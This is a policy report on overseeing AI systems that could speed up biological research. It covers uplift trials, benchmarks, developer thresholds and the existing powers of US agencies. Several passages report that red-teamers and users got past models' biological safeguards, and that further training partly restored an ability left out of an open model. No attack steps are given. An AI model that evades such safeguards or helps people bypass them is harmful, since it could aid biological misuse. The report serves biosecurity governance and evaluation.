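# Governing AI Systems That Could Accelerate Biological Research: Existing Authority, Proposed Institutions and the Role of Legislatures

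## Which AI systems are at issue and what overseeing them involves

Biologists now use artificial intelligence to predict protein shapes, find the mutations behind a disease, write DNA sequences not found in nature and, increasingly, plan and run experiments. The same abilities could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, which makes these systems a matter of biosecurity, the effort to stop people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful organisms on purpose or without permission. Governments must decide who should oversee the systems, and with what legal powers and expertise.

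Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI. No overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins.

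The AI systems at issue are general-purpose models, biological AI models, and AI agents connected to automated laboratories. Different developers build them, and this affects which body could plausibly oversee them.

### General-purpose models

Developers train a general-purpose AI model for many tasks at once. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. A user types a question or uploads a file, and the model returns text, computer code or a plan. The training text includes nearly everything scientists have published, so these models can help a researcher sharpen a question and combine findings from separate fields (Lu and Lewis, *Governance strategies for biological AI*). They can also help with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes CRISPR-GPT,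 a system built on a language model. Junior researchers used it to plan and complete successful gene-editing experiments.

The worry about misuse is that advice guiding a junior scientist through an unfamiliar procedure might also guide someone who means harm. How much a model adds to what people could already do, known as uplift, is disputed. The evidence for uplift so far is stronger for work on a computer than for laboratory work.

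A few large companies build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, so an overseer would have few firms to deal with. A firm that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use it and can end a customer's access.

### Biological AI models

A biological AI model, often called a biological design tool, learns mainly from biological data. One such model, Evo 2, learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA (the paired chemical letters of the genetic code) from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It takes in a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and either predicts how a mutation will affect the sequence's function or generates a new sequence, which can be as long as a small genome.

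AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape molecules take when they combine. The user enters the sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA, along with the chemical formula of any small molecule that might attach to them. The model returns a predicted position for every atom in the combined structure and an estimate of how far off each prediction may be. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested it on 428 known structures of a protein with a small molecule attached. The model placed the small molecule correctly far more often than classical docking software, even though that software used information from the solved structure. This is useful for finding medicines because most drugs are small molecules that attach to proteins.

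The clearest benefit of Evo 2 so far concerns bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. A made-to-order phage might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The worry is that a model able to design a virus against bacteria could, with other training data, help a skilled person alter a virus that infects people. Because of this risk, the developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2* progress note of March 2026, the model's output for human virus proteins is effectively random.

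The developers of the two models also kept different amounts of control over them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities, and published the model's parameters, code and training data. People downloaded it more than 88,000 times from GitHub alone in about a year. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 and at first offered only a free server for non-commercial use. An *Addendum* (2024) to the original paper records that they released the code for running the model six months later. Only non-commercial applicants can get the parameters, and the Google *AlphaFold 3* request form leaves the decision to the company's "sole discretion".

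Few biological tools have the backing of a company as large as Google. Chan and colleagues cite an index that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. University groups commonly build such tools, and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) warns that these groups could not afford to run a system for vetting their users.

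Rules written for chatbots therefore work poorly for biological tools. Some laws select models by the computing power used to train them, on the theory that more computing power makes a model more capable and riskier. Whether that holds for biological tools is an open question, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. A developer can also train a chatbot to decline requests that sound dangerous, but a DNA sequence entered into a biological tool doesn't state the user's purpose. The safeguards have to be outside the model, in the choice of training data, control over access and checks on outputs.

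Language models and specialised tools also raise concerns about different groups of users. At a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that language models make biological knowledge accessible to more people. Others were more concerned about specialised tools, which may expand what sophisticated actors can do.

### AI agents connected to automated laboratories

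An AI agent is a general-purpose model inside software that lets it work through many steps, running other programs and using each result to choose the next step. When those programs control laboratory robots, the agent can run experiments.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the best-documented biological case. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to cut the cost of making protein in a mixture of cell contents, without growing living cells. GPT-5 generated recipes for plates with 384 wells each. A validation program rejected designs that the machines could not carry out, and other software turned the rest into robot instructions. The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured how much protein had formed. GPT-5 then used the measurements to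 generate the next batch of recipes. After six rounds, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best earlier published recipe.

People did more in this experiment than the word "autonomous" suggests. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in the technical paper behind the announcement, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, that staff prepared and loaded the reagents, bought new ones, and improved both the DNA template and the cell extract partway through. They also gave the model internet access and the paper whose record it was trying to beat. The saving came from the whole arrangement, and nobody has separated out the model's share. It also concerns a single test protein. OpenAI's announcement gives the size of the experiment as more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, while the technical paper gives 29,527 on 480, so an overseer would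 want the laboratory's own records.

Smaller teams build such agents too. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) present an agent that converts a plain-language request into instructions for an automated laboratory. The agent produced a valid protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time, though only in simulated laboratories. Google researchers, in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), still describe the step from a design to reliable physical execution as a bottleneck.

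A robotic laboratory can try thousands of mixtures in the time a human team needs to try dozens. But the same equipment could supply practical skill that a would-be attacker lacks, or carry out a harmful procedure without anyone noticing. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because one company supplies the model, another supplies the robots and a customer sets the goal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, states that agents can already select and operate specialised biological tools. A law that assigned chatbots to one regulator and biological tools to another might leave neither responsible for systems that combine the two.

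### Dual use

All three kinds of system are dual use, meaning that people can use them for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The same product can serve both. Lu and Lewis cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model whose developers normally penalised toxic molecules. When the developers made it favour toxic molecules instead, as a demonstration, it listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

Lu and Lewis nevertheless think that the dual-use framing misleads policymakers. It presents government's job as preventing the worst harms while hindering innovation as little as possible, and leaves out how government could promote the benefits, such as by funding work on new antibiotics that the market neglects. This omission matters when designing an overseer, because a body whose only task is to prevent harm has little reason to weigh the harm of delaying an antibiotic. The Belfer Center's *The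 Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats both overreach and weakness as national security risks, because overreach would slow American biomedicine and weak oversight could permit a catastrophe.

### From a digital design to an organism

A biological model produces a file. Someone has to turn it into physical DNA, get that DNA to work inside a cell, and find out whether the result behaves as predicted, which it often does not. The Arc Institute's team tested 285 designs for a phage with just 11 genes, and 16 of them could reproduce and hold back the growth of the target bacteria. AlphaFold 3 can predict plausible-looking structure in regions of a protein that have no fixed shape.

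Even a working organism would probably need several more traits to cause widespread harm, such as efficient growth in its host and the ability to spread. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from end to end and experiments confirmed that it worked. They expect the gap to narrow as laboratories automate, and the Belfer Center likewise judges that the physical obstacles still matter but are weakening.

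The distance between file and organism gives an overseer several places to put a check.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sequences become training material | Database keepers, model developers | Leave out the most sensitive sequences |
| Model | A developer trains and releases a model | Companies, universities, institutes | Test for dangerous capabilities before release |
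| User | Someone runs the model | The developer or a cloud provider, unless the model is open | Verify who the user is and why they need it |
| Synthesis | A supplier or a benchtop machine makes the DNA | Synthesis companies, equipment makers | Screen the order and the customer |
| Laboratory | People or robots build and test the organism | Laboratory operators, funders | Require human approval for risky steps and keep logs |

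The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) identifies the building phase as the point where digital outputs become physical. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research makes a similar distinction. It covers projects that plan to create a dangerous agent from a computer-generated design, but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country or other entity of concern takes part.

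A developer's choice about how to release a model can remove options for overseeing its use. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, favours managed access, in which the conditions for using a tool grow stricter with its risk. One advantage is that vetting users also provides a basis for overseeing what they do. But if the developer has published the model's parameters (open weights), anyone can run a private copy, and nobody can monitor that use or withdraw access. Oversight then has to rely more on checks at synthesis and in the laboratory.

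### Mandate and competence

An overseer needs both a mandate and competence, which are easy to confuse. A mandate is the legal power to demand information, set conditions, block an action or punish. To use that power well, the overseer needs competence, which means staff, money, equipment, access to the systems and, in this field, some secret information about threats.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the US Commerce Department, has considerable relevant expertise but very little authority over AI developers. A White House policy of November 2026 directs it to write standards and tests for companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and NIST also studies how to reduce the risks of AI design tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties in the policy fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers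 of design tools. NIST can develop tests for these tools, but the policy gives it no power to require developers to submit their tools for testing.

Suppose a legislature empowered a health department to block any model that could help someone make a pathogen, but hired nobody who could design tests for that ability. The department would have to rely on the developer's word when deciding whether to block a model.

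### The five tasks of an overseer

Any overseer has to obtain information, judge it, decide what to do, enforce the decision and answer to someone for the result. A recent case illustrates each task. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had used its models in ways that bypassed its biological safeguards, including blocks on users from certain regions. The company described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm.

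The public learned of this because Anthropic published it. An overseer that could not demand the same information would depend on the next company volunteering it. Judging the information is harder, because someone with biological training has to decide whether the work was ordinary research, and the prompts alone may not show that. The overseer then needs a standard for deciding what should follow, such as tighter safeguards or no further action, and the power to make the company comply. A court, a minister or a legislative committee has to be able to demand an explanation if the overseer is too strict or too lenient.

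Judging depends mostly on competence, while deciding and enforcing depend on a mandate. Obtaining information takes both, because a body with the power to demand records must also know which ones to ask for. The Belfer Center finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for requiring pre-release review, outside audits or incident reports, or for stopping a deployment. Those gaps affect every task except enforcing. The tasks can be divided among several bodies. The Belfer Center proposes that government define the safety outcomes and that licensed private auditors do much of the checking.

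### A legislature's two jobs

Legislatures write rules and supervise the agencies that apply them. The rules set out in law who must do what, which agency may check compliance, and what happens to those who refuse. Legislators later examine the agency rather than the developer, checking whether it has used its powers, has the staff it needs, or has missed something. In American usage, "oversight" can mean either an agency monitoring a laboratory or Congress monitoring the agency.

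According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could write the existing executive policies into law or create new regulatory authorities. It could also keep deferring to the executive branch and oversee how agencies carry out policies such as the one on DNA orders.

If Congress leaves a policy to the executive branch instead of legislating, its committees can question officials closely about how they apply it, but the next president can change it. For example, the White House issued a policy on risky pathogen research in 2024. A 2025 presidential order told officials to revise or replace it, and a new policy was out by July 2026.

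## How to measure what a model adds to biological capability

Much of what a language model can tell a user about biology is already in textbooks and on the internet. An overseer therefore needs to measure uplift, which is what the model adds to those resources. Measured uplift depends on who the users are, what they are trying to do and what they can use instead of the model. Studies differ on these points, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

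### Benchmarks and red teams

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote a widely used one, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Novices using models scored only 28%.

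A model can perform far better alone than a person using it does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Benchmark data can also be unrealistically clean. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of daily laboratory work.

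Longer written tasks are closer to actual laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which models write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A language model grades each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. The Institute checked the grading by having some protocols tried in a laboratory.

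When an AI agent does the work itself, the user's skill matters less and a benchmark score is more informative to an overseer. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, which gives agents tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. All the agents tested did better than the median human expert. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts from an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

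In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They can follow up on promising answers, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow, and they often probe a model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. One attack on a model's biological safeguards took 10 minutes of expert time, while a similar attack on a model released six months later took more than seven hours.

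A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none, since a better team or more time might have found one. The Institute also warns that whether a model answers a question may reveal little about risk, because the answer could be wrong or useless to a novice. An overseer needs separate results for what the model can do with its safeguards off and for how well the safeguards resist attack.

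### Uplift trials on a computer

A controlled uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. Early trials found little difference. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, too small to distinguish from chance. They also cite an exercise by RAND, a research organisation, that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

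Trials with later models found much larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

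The UK AI Security Institute reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group using the internet. An odds ratio can overstate the increase in success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

These are large effects, but a plan that earns a good grade may still fail in the laboratory.

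### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public test of whether the advantage carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received only safety training and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

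The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

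The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The last row meets that standard, but it is one of several comparisons and leaves out people who stopped attending.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that participants with AI models succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at least somewhat. Participants with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, though weaker than a result on the outcome chosen beforehand would have been.

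The trial was too small for the main comparison to settle much. A standard formula gives the number of people, n, that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the models, p₂ is the rate with them, and p̄ is the average of the two. With p₁ at 6.6% and n at 76, p₂ is roughly 22%, so about 17 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish the core tasks. The trial used a one-sided test, for which the same formula gives about 20%. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is slightly more favourable. It gives a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%.

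A model that doubled a novice's chances could therefore easily have gone undetected. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, writes that AI "does not yet significantly help novices" with hands-on work. That is right if "significantly" means "statistically significantly", but a policymaker could easily take it to mean that the models don't help.

The conditions of the trial could have biased the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA pieces, which would make success easier than in real life. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

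The models' mistakes may also explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA assembly task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, but only 29 made their last attempt with suitable DNA pieces and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, succeeded. If all 60 had started with the right design and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, since people who got the design right may also have been better at lab work.

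Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The UK AI Security Institute mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but gives no success rates or comparison group. It adds that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and did not find it.

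The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial that involved no laboratory work. Novices wrote plans for a virology task using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, and those using Beam scored lower. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but it doesn't show how much either model helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

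### Whether laboratory skill is still the main barrier

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which reading cannot replace. In a companion essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera adds that if a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the project has less than a 1% chance of success. Help with some of the steps still leaves that chance very low.

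The 2025 trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text. In each group, fewer than 7% finished even a simplified sequence. The trial also left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone working alone would have to do.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so relying on would-be attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. The trial also supports them. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA proved harder than expected, but it depends partly on the kind of desk work that models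 are getting better at.

Under Olvera's arithmetic, gains at each step would also compound. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of the seven steps by 1.42, the trial's estimate, that chance would rise from 50% to 71%, and the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model helps with all of them. The trial showed no such compounding. Its pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical task. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether models can help with the steps that are hardest at the bench. They may be starting to do so, as the UK AI Security Institute found in mid-2025 that models had overtaken experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images.

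Both sides focus mostly on novices. Chan and colleagues think that people with university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Organised groups can pool their skills, and an insider may already have a laboratory. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists. This is a serious gap because they are closer than novices to being able to do harm.

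Capability tests also do not measure motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the few people who want to commit biological attacks have rarely had the expertise. Current evidence suggests that a lack of laboratory skill was a real obstacle for untrained people using 2025 models, but it would be unwise to base policy on the assumption that it will remain one.

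### Assessing biological AI models

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents are blurring the line between the risks from language models and those from biological AI models, because agents could help people modify or build biological models.

Biological models are used mostly by specialists, so a trial with novices is not a natural fit. Assessors instead measure how well a model predicts or designs particular biological properties. Chan and colleagues stress that these are very different achievements. A model that can predict a protein's structure may be far from able to design a working organism, and a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. Assessors must therefore decide which abilities matter, and proposed lists of capabilities of concern are attempts to do this.

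The results are also hard to check. The natural way to test a model's design is to build it, but building a design for a dangerous trait could create the hazard the assessor is trying to prevent. Assessors can use harmless substitutes, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, but must then judge how well the results apply to dangerous designs.

Testing a model only as released may also miss capabilities that others can add through further training. Chan and colleagues cite a study whose researchers trained Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect people, a kind its developers had left out of the training data, and recovered a modest version of one of the abilities that the omission was meant to prevent. A useful assessment of an open-weight model has to include this kind of modification.

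The broadest survey is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, the source of the earlier count of 1,107 tools. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, which means developers were not systematically restricting access to the riskier tools. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23% of top tools have high misuse potential. That is only 13 of the 57 tools examined in detail for the index. Eight of the 13 are fully open, a small enough number that an overseer could examine each one individually. The same notes report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

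### The developers' thresholds

AI developers have had to make decisions before better evidence was available. Several use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Some proposals would turn these thresholds into legal triggers.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers helping skilled teams make novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI's "High" level is similar to CB-1, since it covers meaningful help that would let a novice create a known biological threat.

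Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices in this way, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*. This is consistent with the laboratory trial. The trial's main analysis assumed that models make no difference and looked for strong evidence against that assumption, whereas the companies started from the possibility of serious help and looked for evidence to exclude it. The trial's result was too uncertain to meet either standard, so a scientist can remain unconvinced that there is uplift while a company still cannot dismiss it.

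The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which about 100 experts contributed, came out roughly two weeks before the trial's results. The notes on it cite OpenAI's o3 outperforming 94% of experts at solving problems in virology protocols as a sign that models now supply practical know-how. But most novices in the trial failed even though o3 was one of the models available to them, which is a strong reason not to set a threshold by benchmark scores alone.

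The thresholds also depend on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 compares it with the tools available in 2021, Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet of 2025, and Reflection compared Beam with another recent model. If every developer compared its model with another recent one, each release could appear to add little even as the total increase became large. An overseer should probably set one baseline and keep it for several years.

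### Acting before the evidence is complete

Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the 2025 trial and the publication of its results, and two newer models came out before the sessions ended. Policy can lag even further behind new models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one expert notes that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

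A conclusive trial would take longer because it would have to be larger. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial that measured progress through intermediate steps would need fewer people, but someone would have to show that such progress predicts completing the work.

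In principle, a safeguard is worth having if the probability that it is needed, multiplied by the loss it would then prevent, exceeds the loss it causes. If it would prevent 100 times the loss it causes, a probability above 1% is enough. But nobody knows how large the prevented loss would be, and a large enough guess would justify almost any restriction, including one that delayed new medicines for years. Measures that do little harm and are easy to reverse should therefore require less evidence. A worrying benchmark score might justify identity checks for the most sensitive uses of a model while a trial is under way, but a long ban on a useful biological tool should require much more evidence.

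Averaging the results of tests that disagree would be a mistake, because the tests cover different parts of the work. So far, models have scored high on benchmarks and provided large uplift on computer tasks, but the laboratory trial was inconclusive. The most natural reading is that planning has become easier and that nobody yet knows how much easier the physical work is. That strengthens the case for checks where people order DNA or use laboratory equipment, because those checks would still work if models helped more than the trial could detect.

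An overseer could run benchmarks on every major release and follow up high scores with a short uplift trial. It could also hold larger laboratory trials on a fixed schedule and state in advance which results would lead it to tighten or relax the rules. Each finding should apply only to the model and tools tested, and lapse when either changes substantially. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a rapid evaluation capability for this kind of work, with public findings and protected channels for sensitive details. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would be an obvious candidate to run it.

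Evaluators have the least time when a model's weights will be open. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months, so by the time researchers publish a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, anyone may be able to download a model about as capable as the ones tested. Since nobody can recall published weights, any decision about releasing them has to rest on the evidence available beforehand.

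## What US federal agencies may do under existing law

Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal agency hold back an AI model until such evidence exists. Agencies do have powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as regulating laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, overseeing how research grants are spent and controlling exports of sensitive goods. Most of these powers depend on a physical object, a border or a government grant, and the release of an AI model may involve none of the three.

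| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possessing, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin | Anyone in the United States, whoever pays for the work | Civil fines of $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organisation, before inflation adjustments; five years in prison for unregistered possession, or ten for people barred from access |
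| Conditions on research funding | Seeking or accepting federal money for life sciences research | Researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies | Loss of current funding and five years' ineligibility |
| Export controls | Exporting a controlled item, or a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence | Exporters of the item, or the company that receives the letter | Civil fines; $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
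| Defense Production Act | A presidential decision to use the Act for national defence | Companies that receive an order or a demand for information | A fine and a year in prison |
| CAISI's testing agreements | A developer's decision to sign | Only the developers that sign | None |

### Listed pathogens and biological weapons

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers named pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before it possesses one, and the government vets the people who will have access and inspects the premises. The rules apply equally to private companies and universities.

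These rules do not cover AI models. The programme covers modified versions of listed agents, as well as genetic material that could by itself produce certain listed viruses, but not a sequence in a computer file. Its reliance on a list of named agents also makes it poorly suited to AI-designed organisms. It would still cover a listed virus that a laboratory altered on a model's advice, but it would not cover something dangerous built from an unlisted relative until officials added it to the list.

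Criminal law covers some of what the list leaves out. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. A later amendment created a separate offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can bring these charges even when the agent is on no list, but nobody is responsible for inspecting laboratories for violations beforehand.

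### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Grants give the government wider reach because agencies can attach conditions that the law does not impose on everyone. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) relies on this power to bar federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include helping the agent spread, making it resist treatment, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct agent.

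Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, according to a summary by CITI Program, which provides research-ethics and compliance training. The new policy covers research based on what it could lead to. An AI-designed virus that matches no named pathogen can therefore fall under the funding ban even if the Select Agent Program does not cover it.

Work that might have one of the seven outcomes but is not clearly banned goes through review. The lead researcher declares in writing whether a proposal could qualify. If it could, the researcher and a review group at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to change the experiment so that no banned work takes place. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers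 said the rules did not apply. The policy requires the body to have expertise in fields ranging from microbiology to cybersecurity and law enforcement, but does not name AI or computational biology.

A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. New grants must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false certification to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss.

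The policy prohibits purely computational work only if it involves an "entity of concern". Otherwise, a researcher may use federal money to train a genome model or to design a new virus with one. If the researcher then proposes to build that virus, the ban or the review applies just as it would to a design made without AI.

The policy's definitions explain most of this split. The gain-of-function rules cover research with a biological agent, meaning an organism, infectious material or a component of one that can cause harm, so they do not cover work on computer files alone. The ban on working with entities of concern covers all life sciences research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics. A federally funded project to train a genome model would therefore break the ban if part of it took place in a country of concern, or if a listed institution or person did part of it outside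 the United States. Officials had until mid-November 2026 to draw up the lists.

AI-designed organisms will be hard to classify before anyone has built them. The policy says that research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but experts have little experience on which to base that judgment when a sequence is unlike any in nature. The classification may also depend on how many designs a project tests. In the Arc Institute's phage experiment, about 6% of the designs worked, so a single design would probably have failed, while a batch of 285 was very likely to contain some that worked. It makes sense to judge the whole batch, since the policy's definitions refer to the research rather than to each design.

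For AI itself, the policy provides only that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor developments. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls this group a new oversight body, but that overstates its role, because the policy gives it no power to demand information from a developer or to stop anything.

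Federal agencies also have limited power over privately funded research. An institution that accepts any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the definitions and report privately funded work of the risky kinds once a year. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent, though refusing could count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract. In a footnote, the U.S. government concedes that stopping all such research would require further action by Congress.

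The policy was also slow to take effect. The NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the release date as 28 July, eight days after the date on the policy itself, and agencies then had up to 180 days to add the policy's terms to their grants. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work stays in force until the new guidance and review system are ready.

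### Export controls, the Defense Production Act and voluntary testing

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, including many pathogens and some laboratory equipment. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

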